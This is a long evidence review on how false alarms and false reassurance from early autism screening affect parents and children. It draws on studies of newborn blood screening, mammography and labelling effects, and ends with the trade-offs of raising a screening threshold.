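Of the factors that affect how parents react, waiting for further testing has the most evidence behind it. *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* quotes the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2016 view that anxiety about further testing is a particular concern where a shortage of resources delays that testing, although the task force also thought the harms of screening were likely to be small.

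Studies of parents whose children are being assessed fit this view. In *Family-Centered Care*, a survey of parents whose children were being assessed for autism, most parents reported moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression, even when they felt that the professionals were communicating well. In *‘Until You Get the Diagnosis You're Forever in Limbo’*, parents waiting for a child's assessment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) described dealing with mounting appointments and paperwork as well as the child's distress, and one had started taking an antidepressant for anxiety. Most of these families were living with a child who was struggling, so the wait can't account for all of their unhappiness. A family whose child was wrongly flagged might have an easier time at home, but it faces the same uncertainty for just as long.

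Some of the wait is avoidable. The Transmitter's *Average autism diagnosis delayed by more than two years* describes a pilot study at a Boston hospital in which training one primary care paediatrician to diagnose autism cut the wait for a developmental assessment from 135 days to 68. That reduction would spare a family with a false alarm about two months of uncertainty, without any change to the test or its threshold.

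In routine care, though, many families are never referred for an assessment. According to another report in The Transmitter, only about 11% of 2,882 children who screened positive were referred for a full autism evaluation. In the survey by Aishworiya and colleagues, 625 of the 669 caregivers whose children were flagged went on to an assessment. A parent who learns that a child may be autistic and then gets no appointment is in a very different position from one who can get an answer through a free video assessment. Kate Wallis, one of the researchers behind the referral figures, suggests that some paediatricians hold back when they are unsure because they don't want to worry parents. These doctors are in effect applying a higher threshold of their own, and nobody is checking how many autistic children it misses.

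How parents get the news probably matters too, although no study described here compared different messages. CHOP's *Black Mothers' Perspectives on Early Autism Screening* draws on interviews with 11 mothers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey whose toddlers had screened positive. Only one said her child did not have autism, so this is evidence about flags in general. The mothers wanted to hear the result from their own paediatrician, preferably face to face. One said she would accept it from somebody else but would then check with her paediatrician, and another thought "automated stuff" too impersonal for news about a child. Several searched Google or asked other parents on Facebook. An app that sends a flag straight to a parent's phone would do roughly what these mothers didn't want, and parents might well find an explanation online before a doctor could give one.

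What parents are told must matter as well as who tells them. In the diabetes review, eight studies looked at genetic tests, which show only that a child was born with a raised risk. They found either no significant rise in parents' anxiety or levels that were normal or below the clinical cut-off. Parents were much more upset to learn that their child had antibodies, a sign that the disease process may have begun. They could react to a developmental flag in either way, depending on whether they hear "your child may be autistic" or "about one in ten children with this score is autistic".

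However, a clinic can use the milder wording only if it is true. The reassuring email was accurate because the project's threshold was so low that most flags were false. A clinic using a stricter screen such as SACS-R, which had a PPV above 80% in the Australian study, would send far fewer false alarms, but it could not honestly tell parents that the assessment will often find nothing. Each false alarm would probably hurt more, so raising the threshold would reduce the total harm proportionally less than the number of false alarms.

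Parents' reactions should depend heavily on whether they were already worried, but the evidence on this is poor. A flag may be a relief to a mother who has been telling her family for months that something is wrong, but it is a shock to a father who has noticed nothing. Universal screening exists partly to reach parents like him. *Caregiver's Experience of Universal ASD Screening* (Villalobos, Gabrielsen and colleagues, 2016) covered 24 caregivers, about 6 of whom had had no concerns beforehand. Thirteen of the children were autistic and 11 had a language delay instead. Parents' stress was similarly high in both groups, which suggests that learning it wasn't autism did not remove the strain, though the language delay alone could explain this. All 24 caregivers said they would take part again with a younger child. None of these figures separate the parents who had been worried from those who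 had not.

Culture affects which parents are worried before a flag. Twelve of the 26 mothers in the study by Kizildag and colleagues were immigrants, from twelve countries. They followed their children's development differently from the American-born mothers and described a mismatch between their own ideas and those behind American screening. Kizildag and colleagues argue that such parents are less likely to raise a concern with a doctor and so may gain more from routine screening. That seems right for a child who needs help, but a mother whose expectations of a toddler differ from those behind the screening form is also less prepared for a flag and has less basis for judging whether it is wrong.

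First-time parents react more strongly. In the large survey, 42.6% of them reported a negative feeling, compared with 27.7% of other parents. First-time parents have no older child for comparison, so a question about pointing or pretend play may be how they first learn that these behaviours matter. They were also more likely to report positive feelings (90.3% against 82.6%). Mothers with degrees showed the same pattern, so both groups may have paid more attention to the questionnaires or been more willing to describe their feelings. Aishworiya and colleagues suggest that services with limited money should offer support, from online information to counselling, to first-time parents and to those whose child screens positive.

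*Impact of screening programmes for type 1 diabetes in youth*, which pooled earlier studies, found the opposite pattern, with more anxiety among parents with less education. Both results could be true, since more educated parents may think harder about a questionnaire, while less educated parents may find it harder to get a frightening result explained. If so, a programme that surveys parents only about the questionnaire could offer support to the wrong families.

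## Does a withdrawn label still change how a child is seen and treated?

After a false alarm, some parents go on treating a healthy child as fragile for months, but there is little evidence that this changes the child. A labelling effect is a change in how people see or treat someone that comes from the label, not the condition. The usual explanation is that the label changes what adults expect, which affects how they watch and treat the child, and the child may then change in response. The parents of the invented boy might keep him away from a noisy playgroup because they half expect him not to cope. He would then get less practice with other children and might eventually cope less well.

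Parents may worry about a child without treating him differently, and treating him differently may not affect him. Most of the research also concerns people whose label was correct, or who had not been told it was wrong.

### The early studies

In 1964 Green and Solnit described 25 children who had recovered from an illness or accident that their parents had expected to kill them. The children had difficulty separating from their parents, behaved like younger children, worried too much about their bodies and did poorly at school. Green and Solnit called this "vulnerable child syndrome" and suggested that the parents' expectation of an early death had disturbed the children's development.

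The theory is plausible, but we can't learn from 25 troubled children how many others had a similar scare and did well. A serious illness might also hold a child back whatever the parents expect. *Later Psychosocial Sequelae of Early Childhood Illness (Severe Croup)* reports a better comparison, from 12 families where only one child had had severe croup before the age of five. Several years later, parents rated that child and a sibling, and the children rated their parents' attitudes. The researchers found lasting disturbances in the relationship between the parents and the child who had been ill. Comparing siblings rules out many differences between families, but the study was very small, and the children who had been ill had been in real danger.

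Bush and Levy (2024), in *Past as Prologue*, complain that researchers often cite Green and Solnit (1964) as if most parents reacted to a false positive with lasting, harmful anxiety. Green and Solnit studied parents who kept mourning long after a real threat of death had passed, and stressed how relieved families were once they talked about it. Bush and Levy are right that this is a poor guide to a false alarm, because parents whose toddler scores 3 on a questionnaire have not spent weeks expecting him to die.

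Abraham Bergman and Stanley Stamm came closer to answering this question in 1967, when they studied Seattle schoolchildren who were thought to have a heart condition. Most had healthy hearts, but many of these healthy children were still restricted, for example by being kept out of sports. Bergman and Stamm estimated that being wrongly thought to have heart disease disabled more children than heart disease itself did. Illness could not explain why the parents of the healthy children had changed their behaviour. But some of these parents had probably never been clearly told that their child was healthy, so the study is better evidence of what a wrong label can do than of which effects remain after it is corrected.

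The best-known study of labelling concerns adults. In *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978), Haynes and colleagues followed Canadian steelworkers found to have high blood pressure in workplace screening. The men's absence rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, while absence in the whole workforce rose by 9%. Learning of the condition was one of the main factors associated with the rise. Among men who had not known they had high blood pressure, absence was unrelated to how high it was or whether they had started treatment, so neither the illness nor the drugs seem a likely cause.

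The true rise could have been anything from under one day to nearly ten. Men who didn't take their pills also missed more work, which may have more to do with the men than with the label. Johnston, Gibson and colleagues later found that absence stayed high for four years. In the fifth year, the men with high blood pressure earned $1,093 (Canadian) less than 230 matched colleagues, although their incomes had been similar before screening. But the men who had already known about their condition lost income too, which a new label can't easily explain.

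The two groups of men reported similar psychological well-being, but a questionnaire about their feelings would not have shown whether the label was keeping some of them at home. The survey of parents by Aishworiya and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Newborns whose blood test was wrong

Newborn blood screening is the closest measured parallel to a false alarm about autism. It tests for rare diseases, and further tests clear many of the babies it flags. Researchers can compare the families of these babies with families whose babies were never flagged. The parallel is imperfect because some of the diseases can kill, but doctors usually confirm or rule them out within days or weeks, while an autism assessment can take months.

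As early as 1968, Rothenberg and Sills, two doctors at a Bronx hospital, reported seeing two to four families a month with what they called "PKU anxiety syndrome" (quoted in Bush and Levy). The parents still believed that their babies were or would become disabled, despite repeated negative tests for PKU (phenylketonuria), an inherited disease that causes intellectual disability if untreated. The report doesn't show how common this was among all parents whose babies had a false positive.

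Tu, He and colleagues (2012), in *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China*, compared the parents of 49 Beijing infants who had false-positive results with the parents of 42 infants who had normal results. They contacted the false-positive group more than six months after doctors had ruled out disease. In that group, 21% of mothers said their child needed extra care, compared with 5% of mothers in the normal group, and 39% worried about their child's future development, compared with 10%. Fathers' answers to these questions did not differ between the groups.

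The mothers also completed a questionnaire about parenting stress. Those whose child had a false positive scored higher, and the gap was wider on questions about how difficult the child was than on questions about the mother's own distress, as we would expect if the flag had changed how they saw the child. American mothers interviewed at least six months after a false positive also saw their children as needing more care, according to Relias Media's *Newborn screening*.

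However, the two groups in Beijing were not well matched. The children with a false positive were about a year old on average and the others under seven months, and a one-year-old is harder to look after, whatever the blood test showed. Their families were also poorer and less educated. The 21% and 5% represent about ten mothers and two mothers respectively. A simple test on those counts gives roughly a 3% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap, whereas Tu and colleagues report less than 0.1%. The difference in worry about development is statistically stronger, but the children's ages could affect that too.

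Studies that directly measured how vulnerable parents think their child is have mostly found no lasting change. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* (Chudleigh and Holder, 2024) reviewed 24 papers, many of them on cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestion. French and Canadian parents whose children had false positives for cystic fibrosis did not, on average, see them as especially vulnerable. *Psychosocial Impact of a True-Positive, False-Positive, or Inconclusive Newborn Bloodspot Screening Result* (van den Heuvel, van der Pal and colleagues, 2024) also found no difference in the Netherlands, at five weeks or at four months. But only 20 parents with a false positive answered the first questionnaire and 14 the second, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

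A general scale may also miss a specific fear. In one American study in the review, parents whose babies turned out to carry a single cystic fibrosis gene watched them closely for signs of breathing trouble. Carriers are healthy, but their carrier status is real and permanent, which makes the label harder to put aside. In another American study, among parents whose babies had a false positive for cystic fibrosis, 8% said it had definitely changed their plans for more children and 22% were unsure. Because the disease is inherited, some of them may have had good reason to reconsider.

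### What reassures parents afterwards

Holder, Musa and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening*, interviewed 28 English parents whose babies had been flagged for severe combined immunodeficiency, in which a baby can't fight infections. The programme's positive predictive value was 2.11%, so about 98% of flags were wrong. Some parents kept their child away from other people even after the all-clear. One mother avoided soft play and baby groups, and went to the shops only in the evening, when they were quieter.

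She also mentioned that her daughter had another condition, so the flag may not have been the main reason. This difficulty is common because premature and sick babies are more likely to get a false positive, and their parents have other reasons to be cautious. Eleven of the 28 parents had heard about the flag while their baby was still in hospital.

Many of the other parents relaxed once their child had recovered from a few ordinary infections, since each recovery was evidence that the immune system worked. Parents have no comparable evidence after a false alarm about autism. Many toddlers line up their toy cars or have tantrums in supermarkets, but a parent who has spent months learning the signs of autism may take this behaviour as evidence that the specialist was wrong. A labelling effect could therefore last longer after an autism flag than after a wrong blood test, even though the blood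 test is more frightening at first. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### Do these children see doctors more often?

Studies of medical records conflict on how parents behave after a false positive, even though the records don't depend on what parents remember or are willing to admit. Medical Xpress' *Parents' anxiety about newborn screening results* (2011) describes a University of Michigan study of nearly 50,000 children in their first year, 818 of whom had had a false positive. Most of those 818 had no more visits than other children, but babies born prematurely had more outpatient visits if they had had a false positive.

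*Parent Experience With False-Positive Newborn Screening Results for Cystic Fibrosis*, an Ontario study by Hayeems, Miller and colleagues, found that children with a false positive were more likely than others to have had more than two outpatient visits, and to have had more than two hospital admissions. Yet Chudleigh and Holder report that the mothers were no more anxious than a control group and did not see their children as unusually vulnerable. Either the mothers acted more cautiously than they felt, or the children needed more care.

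A second Ontario study suggests that the children's health is at least part of the explanation. In *The health system impact of false positive newborn screening results*, Karaceper, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016) compared 43 children who had a false positive for MCADD, a metabolic disease, with more than 545,000 who had tested negative. About 26% of the false-positive group were premature, compared with 8% of the others. After adjusting for prematurity and birth weight, the researchers found that the false-positive group had 42% more physician visits and 2.3 times as many hospital admissions in the first year. They found no significant difference after the first birthday.

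Parents decide whether to take a baby to an emergency department, but doctors decide whether to admit one. If frightened parents were behind the extra care, emergency visits should have risen clearly. They did not, though with only 43 children a moderate rise is still possible. The figures may instead reflect babies who were somewhat less healthy, or doctors who were more careful with babies they knew had once been flagged. The doctors' extra care would also be a labelling effect, but a survey of parents could not detect it. Some of the visits to physicians must also have been for the tests that cleared the baby.

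The Dutch researchers removed two of these problems by leaving out premature babies and subtracting one visit for the follow-up test. Parents with a false positive still reported more visits to a paediatrician at four months, but this group numbered only 14. The Michigan study is far larger, but it covered only children on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. Beth Tarini, who led it, pointed out that these parents may have had trouble getting appointments, and that anxious parents might restrict a child's activities instead of calling a doctor. A false positive may add some medical visits in the first year, but part of the increase in the Canadian studies probably comes from the babies' health.

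Although this evidence is uncertain, screening programmes already try to limit false alarms. *Constructing a Bioethical Framework to Evaluate and Optimise Newborn Bloodspot Screening* (Armstrong, Frith and colleagues, 2020) cites a European standard that cystic fibrosis screening should have a PPV above 30%. The M-CHAT's PPV in Philadelphia was 14.6%, less than half that threshold.

### A randomised trial of developmental screening

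Very few studies of newborn screening follow the child long enough to see whether the parents' expectations come true. Sébert, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosocial issues of neonatal screening in the context of its major expansion*, reviewed 77 publications and found that most were about parents in the first few years after an abnormal result, and few included the views of the people who had been screened.

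An older Canadian trial did look at the children, and it tested developmental screening itself. In *Evaluation of public health preschool child developmental screening* (1987), researchers randomly assigned the 4,797 children registering for kindergarten in three Ontario school districts to one of three groups. One group took a developmental test. Children who failed it were referred to their doctor, a nurse discussed them with their teacher and monitored them at school, and their parents received counselling. The second group took the test without any follow-up, and the third was not tested.

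At the end of the third school year, flagged children who had received the follow-up did no better or worse on academic, cognitive and developmental tests than flagged children who had not. Their parents reported no difference in mental, social or behavioural well-being. But parents in the follow-up group worried more about their child's school progress, and the researchers suspected a harmful labelling effect.

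This is the best evidence here that a developmental flag can affect parents for years. It also suggests that parents can stay worried without the child doing measurably worse. But nobody had withdrawn these labels, and the results don't report the wrongly flagged children separately. The follow-up may also have helped some children and held others back, leaving the average unchanged. The parents' worry had some basis, because the flagged children had substantially more school problems than those who had passed the test.

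### The same child with a different label

Experiments avoid the problem that flagged children may really be different, because the researcher chooses the label. In a 1986 study by Marilyn Stern and Katherine Hildebrandt, mothers played with an unfamiliar baby whom the researchers had described as either premature or full-term. All the babies were full-term. Mothers told the baby was premature touched it less and gave it a toy meant for a younger child, and those babies were less active. So a false label can affect an adult's expectations, her behaviour and the baby's response in a single play session. It is less clear that the same would happen between a mother and a child she has known for two years.

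Labels given to older children have mixed effects. Jeneva Ohan and colleagues (2011) asked teachers and education students to read descriptions of children with symptoms of ADHD, with or without the diagnosis. The label made them feel more negative and less confident about managing the child, but it also made them take the problem more seriously and be more willing to help. These were reactions to a written description, and a teacher with a real child would know much more about them.

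The longest-running dispute is about teachers' expectations. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reports an experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. In fact they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. By the end of the year, the chosen children in the two youngest grades had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, but the older ones showed little sign of this. Critics objected that the test was unreliable for children so young.

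Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments of this kind and found that the effect on IQ depended on how well teachers already knew their pupils, and was close to zero when they had known them for more than about two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed decades of research in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do influence pupils, but that the effect is usually small and tends not to build up over time, though it may be larger for children from stigmatised groups. They also argued that expectations predict how pupils will do mainly because teachers are often right about them. This matters for the Ontario trial because, if a teacher expects little of a flagged child who then struggles, the flag may simply have been informative.

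These findings suggest that a withdrawn flag has the least influence on people who know the child well. Parents have thousands of hours of other evidence about their toddler, though they also have the most reason to dwell on the flag. A new teacher or doctor who finds "positive autism screen" in a child's file has almost nothing to compare it with. Clinics that keep the flag in an electronic record should therefore put the all-clear next to it, so that readers see both.

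In all these experiments, the adults still believed the label when they judged the child. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested withdrawal in 1975, though not with children. They gave students false scores on a task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the scores were made up. Students who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly. People probably find reasons to believe a result while they think it is true, and still have those reasons after it is withdrawn. For example, a mother who has spent three months remembering every time her son ignored his name still has those memories after the specialist says he is not autistic.

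### What a label can give

A label can also improve how people treat someone. Noah Sasson and Kerrianne Morrison (2019) showed observers short videos of autistic adults and found that first impressions were better when the observers knew about the diagnosis. If people know that a child melting down in a supermarket is autistic, they may be more patient with him and blame his parents less. A diagnosis can also help a child get therapy and support at school, and some of the parents Eilenberg and colleagues interviewed found services even through a false alarm.

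These benefits are much weaker once the label proves wrong. The autistic adults' behaviour made more sense to observers who knew the reason, but autism can't explain the behaviour of a child who doesn't have it. The child can no longer get services that require a diagnosis, and the parents may still have any doubts the flag created. Some people find value in the experience itself, though that doesn't justify frightening them. Chudleigh and Holder describe American parents who felt that a false positive for cystic fibrosis had brought them closer together or given them a new perspective on their lives.

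Parents probably find it easier to give up a wrong label when their child turns out to have some other difficulty, as many wrongly flagged children do. A language delay, for example, gives them a new label to replace the old one, whereas the parents of a child with no difficulties are told only that nothing is wrong.

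## When does an all-clear fail to reassure, or reassure wrongly?

Most people seem to recover within months of an all-clear, but some still fear the condition years after further tests have ruled it out. False reassurance occurs when the family of a child who has the condition takes comfort from a negative result, and they may then wait longer to ask for help. A higher alarm threshold leaves less residual worry because fewer families get a false alarm, but it causes more false reassurance because more children with the condition test negative.

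### Three years after a false alarm

The best long-term evidence on worry that persists after an all-clear comes from breast screening. In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed 272 Danish women whose mammogram (a breast X-ray) had wrongly suggested cancer, 174 who had cancer and 864 with normal results. The women answered the same questionnaire up to five times over three years, covering 12 outcomes that included anxiety, sleep and how often they examined their own breasts.

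Just before their follow-up examination, the women with a false positive scored nearly 6 points higher for anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 18, than women with normal results. Their scores were about as high as those of the women who turned out to have cancer. The gap between the false-positive and normal-result groups shrank to about 2.4 points a month after the all-clear and 0.9 points after three years. At three years the women with a false positive still scored worse on all 12 outcomes, but only four of the differences met the study's strict standard for statistical significance, and anxiety was not among them.

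Twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a woman who sleeps badly will tend to score high for anxiety as well. Nobody had asked the women before the mammogram how they felt, so part of the small remaining gap may have existed already. *Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening* (2023) followed up the women after 12 to 14 years. Those with a false positive had higher average scores on all 14 outcomes measured by then, but the only significant difference was on a scale of changes in values and outlook on life.

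The original study's most striking claim is also based on that scale. It claimed that after six months a false positive had changed women's outlook as much as cancer had. The figures don't quite support this. On a scale from 0 to 12, women with false positives scored 1.7 points higher than women with normal results, and women with cancer scored 2.9 points higher. The difference between the false-positive and cancer groups narrowly missed the study's standard for significance. The scale also counts change in either direction, so a woman who had become more optimistic scored the same as one who had become more pessimistic.

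In Norway, most of the effect of a false positive had faded within six months. *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway* (Solbjør, Forsmo and colleagues, 2018) used a translation of the Danish questionnaire and found that, at six months, women with a false positive differed significantly from women with normal results only in self-examination and outlook on life. But just 52 women with a false positive answered at six months, so the study could have missed other differences. The anxiety gap between the two groups was then 0.5 points, about half the Danish gap at six months. The Norwegian women had also been less anxious at the start, perhaps because they got their first questionnaire at home with the recall letter, while the Danish women filled theirs in at the clinic, minutes before the examination.

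Waiting is distressing at the time, but it is less clear that a longer wait leaves more worry after the all-clear. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, found no significant link among the 272 Danish women. But 179 of them got the all-clear on the day of their follow-up visit, and only 11 waited more than 120 days. A month after the all-clear, the true average score for those 11 could have been anywhere from about 10 points lower to 9 points higher than for the same-day group. The same-day group averaged under 10, so the study could have missed a near doubling of distress. Heleno and colleagues cite an earlier cohort in which 100 women who waited six or twelve months for a final answer were more distressed than women who got a quick one. Those waits are much closer to what a family faces after an autism flag.

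Some worry after an all-clear is reasonable. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) found that Swedish women with a false positive were more likely than others to develop breast cancer for up to 20 years afterwards. A woman who examines her breasts more often after a false alarm may be responding sensibly. The parents of a wrongly flagged child with a language delay may also be sensible to keep listening carefully to how he talks. The parents of the invented boy, who has no delay, would gain nothing from the same vigilance.

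### General and specific questionnaires

Reviews that find only short-lived anxiety after screening rely heavily on general questionnaires. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, reviewed 31 studies covering seven cancers and concluded that the psychological effects were fairly small and soon passed, even after a false positive. The studies most often used the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which asks how tense or calm people feel without mentioning any disease. The review covered only the first year after screening. Three of its four authors worked for GRAIL, a company that develops cancer screening tests, though other researchers conducted the studies.

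A questionnaire about the feared disease can give a different result from a general one, even for the same women. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women with false positives 18 months after screening and found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammogram had been normal. Yet both groups reported the same quality of life, so a general questionnaire would probably have found no effect. Most of the women with a false positive looked back on it as one of many minor stresses, although 5% called it the worst thing they had ever experienced.

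Solbjør and colleagues describe the same pattern in a meta-analysis of mammography studies. False positives had little effect on general measures but significantly affected fear of breast cancer and self-examination. General measures can miss benefits too. In *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening*, distress about ovarian cancer fell over four months among 560 women with normal results, but their scores for depression and general mood did not change.

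The choice of questionnaire therefore explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show how much harm there is. A questionnaire designed specifically for false alarms can detect changes too small to matter in daily life, and a difference of 0.9 points out of 18 may be that small.

Comparing everyone offered or given screening with people who were not is a good way to judge a whole programme but a poor way to detect harm to the few who get false positives. *Emotional impact of screening* (Collins, Lopez and Marteau, 2011) pooled randomised trials that made this comparison and found that screening had no effect on adults' anxiety beyond four weeks. In England, about 4% of women screened for breast cancer are recalled and about three quarters of those don't have it, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*, so about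 3% get a false positive. If each of them became substantially more anxious, by half a standard deviation, the average for all screened women would rise by only 0.015 standard deviations. The pooled trials could not reliably detect a rise that small, because their margin of error was about 0.1 in each direction.

### Why "nothing is wrong" may not be enough

Doctors often order a test hoping that a normal result will calm the patient. Rolfe and Burton (2013) pooled 14 randomised trials involving 3,828 patients who had symptoms but were unlikely to be seriously ill, and compared those sent for tests with those who were not. Testing made no significant difference to worry about illness (measured in three trials) or to general anxiety (measured in two), though patients who had tests made somewhat fewer visits to a doctor afterwards.

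The evidence is weaker than Petrie and Sherriff (2013) say in their commentary on this work, which claims that the findings demonstrate its title, *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*. The odds of worrying after a test could have been anything from 45% lower to 39% higher than without one. The untested patients had also seen a doctor, who may have reassured them.

Unlike families in a screening programme, these patients had gone to the doctor with a symptom, which a normal result often left unexplained. Parents of children with a heart murmur are a closer parallel, because a doctor hears an unusual sound in a child who seems well and a scan then shows whether it matters. *Parental anxiety levels before and after pediatric cardiology evaluation with echocardiography* (2026) reports that parents' anxiety fell significantly after the scan, by a similar amount whether the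 heart was normal or had a harmless variation. In an earlier study it describes, parents whose child had a minor anomaly that needed follow-up remained more worried than the others on some questions. An all-clear for autism may convince parents less, because there is no scan to show them.

Petrie and Sherriff suggest several reasons why reassurance fails. Patients have often formed a theory about their illness before the result arrives, and may take "normal" to mean that the doctor hasn't yet found the cause. Anxious people also look for signs of trouble and tend to interpret them negatively. Petrie and Sherriff argue that offering a less serious explanation usually works better than saying only that nothing is wrong. For the invented boy, a specialist might explain that he often ignores his name because he is absorbed in his toys, and that he shares his interest in other ways.

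They also recommend explaining before the test what it looks for and what a normal result would mean. Petrie and colleagues tried this in 2007 with 92 chest-pain patients at a heart clinic in New Zealand. One group got the usual information, a second also got a pamphlet, and a third got the pamphlet and a short talk with a health psychologist. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results* (Hicks, Cocks and colleagues, 2014) reports that a month later, 69% of those who had the talk counted as reassured, compared with 40% of those who had only the pamphlet. On the average reassurance score, though, only the difference between the talk and the usual information was statistically significant.

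Hicks and colleagues then tested the talk with 120 patients in Manchester, with a nurse giving it instead of a psychologist. The talk made no difference to reassurance after a month, which averaged 34.2 points out of 50 with it and 33.7 without it. But every patient in this trial had read the pamphlet, so the result is evidence against adding a conversation to the pamphlet, not against explaining things in advance. About a quarter of the patients also turned out to have heart disease, so the explanation had to serve a different purpose for them.

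Larger trials support explanation more generally. *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance* (2015) pooled 14 trials with 4,872 patients who had recent back pain. Patients given structured information about their condition were slightly less worried than the others, both soon afterwards and in the longer term. Doctors reassured patients more effectively than nurses or physiotherapists did, which fits with the mothers CHOP interviewed wanting to hear from their own paediatrician. However, patients can feel back pain improving, and these trials didn't test what to say after a false alarm.

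ecancer's *High proportion of women experience anxiety following false positive screening mammography* reports a Swedish study in which about a third of women with a false positive still felt its effects up to a year later. Women were more likely to be affected if they were dissatisfied with the information they got or if the clinic asked them to return early for another check. If the same is true of developmental screening, telling the parents of a borderline child to come back in six months could prolong their worry, even though it may be the right medical advice.

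### When a pass is wrong

Parents can easily read too much into a negative screen. In the Philadelphia study, a negative result on the M-CHAT lowered a child's chance of autism only from about 1 in 45 to about 1 in 69.

For a child who was already more likely to be autistic, a pass leaves a good deal of risk. About 20% of the younger siblings of autistic children are also autistic. If the checklist were as accurate for them as for the Philadelphia toddlers, a pass would lower that 20% only to about 14%. *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice* makes the same point about adults who cough up blood, 3% of whom have lung cancer even after a clear chest X-ray. It advises doctors to refer these patients without waiting for the X-ray. A parent's specific worry about a toddler deserves similar weight, whatever the checklist score.

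Passing a screen can delay help in several ways. A mother who has noticed that her daughter rarely looks at her may decide that the girl is just independent. If she does mention it, the doctor may see the normal score and suggest waiting. The next routine screen may be six months away, or, if this was the last one, there may be no other check before school. Urkin, Bar-David and Porter (2015), in *Should We Consider Alternatives to Universal Well-Child Behavioral-Developmental Screening?*, write that parents of missed children "enjoy a false sense of security" and that a late diagnosis almost certainly follows. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of the delay.

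Researchers have found that adults can wait longer for a diagnosis when their first test is normal. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* describes such delays among lung cancer patients with a normal first chest X-ray and people with rheumatoid arthritis whose first blood test was negative. Women with ovarian cancer also waited longer if their blood test was normal, but most of them were still diagnosed at an early stage, while most women with abnormal results were not.

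That last finding shows why it is hard to blame the negative result for the delay. Tests tend to miss mild, early or unusual cases, which doctors would probably take longer to recognise anyway. The same is likely true of autism, because a toddler who passes a questionnaire may have subtler signs than one who fails it. If missed children are diagnosed a year later than flagged ones, the pass may not have caused all of that delay. A fairer comparison would be with similar children who were never screened.

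A negative result also reassures some people for longer than others. In focus groups for *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, some participants thought a clear result might lead them to play down a new symptom for a while, but they expected to see a doctor if it continued. They found it easier to believe that other people would delay. An adult can notice that a pain has persisted, but parents waiting for a toddler to start talking see no new symptom, only the continued absence of something that many children do late.

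A negative result may also comfort people about conditions the test doesn't cover. In *Women's Experience with Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing and Emotional Well-being and Satisfaction*, 64% of 656 pregnant women with a normal result felt strongly that it gave them enough certainty about whether their child had a disorder. The blood test they took looks mainly for a few chromosome conditions. Some of the women may have been thinking only of those, but others probably took the result as a wider guarantee. Similarly, parents might take a pass on an autism checklist as a sign that their son's speech is fine.

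A false alarm can even delay help later. Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, reviewed what happens when people whose symptoms turned out not to be cancer develop new ones. They were concerned about both patients who were reassured too much and those who were supported too little. However, most of the evidence comes from small studies in which people who already had cancer looked back, according to *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*. With autism, the risk would be that parents who felt foolish after a false alarm say nothing a year later, when their child is struggling to make friends.

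### Which mistake do parents expect to be worse?

Most parents expect a missed case to upset them more than a false alarm. Washington, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Parent attitudes towards predictive testing for autism in the first year*, interviewed parents of babies aged 6 to 13 months about an imaginary brain scan that could tell whether a baby was likely to develop autism. Thirty interviews were with parents who already had an autistic child and 25 with parents who did not. When asked which wrong result would be more stressful, parents chose a false negative in 19 of 24 interviews in the first group and 16 of 23 in the second.

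Most parents feared a false negative more than a false positive, mainly because they feared losing time. One imagined wondering whether the family had missed a "crucial window" for helping the child. Many expected a false positive to leave them frustrated or annoyed about wasted appointments, and some thought a little unnecessary therapy would do no harm. But one of the minority who feared a false positive more said she would keep waiting for autism to appear and would attribute everything her daughter did to it.

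These reactions were imagined, and people often misjudge what they will feel or do. Of the women Gram and colleagues interviewed after a false positive, 98% said they would attend another screening. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that in American records of more than 3.5 million screenings, only 61% of women returned after a false positive that needed early follow-up, compared with 77% after a normal result. The comparison is rough because the countries and decades differ.

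The parents' answer also depends on how well early help works. Washington and colleagues point out that no autism-specific therapy was yet clinically available for babies in their first year, and that three recent reviews had found only small, non-significant effects from very early programmes. A parent who knew this might worry less about a false negative at nine months, though not necessarily about one at two years.

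More importantly, the interviewer asked parents to compare one false negative with one false positive, and gave them no figures for the test's accuracy. A threshold usually involves many false positives for each missed child. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey that did include figures. Over 60% of the 1,018 women surveyed were prepared to accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. But the reviewers had only moderate confidence in this kind of evidence, partly because many women didn't seem to understand the drawbacks of screening.

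### What a higher threshold changes

In the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, the test wrongly flagged 1,940 children and missed 30. Suppose the clinics raise the threshold so that the test flags 70% of the children with the condition instead of 90%, and 8% of the others instead of 20%. False alarms fall to 776, sparing 1,164 families. But the test now misses 90 children, so 60 more families wrongly get an all-clear.

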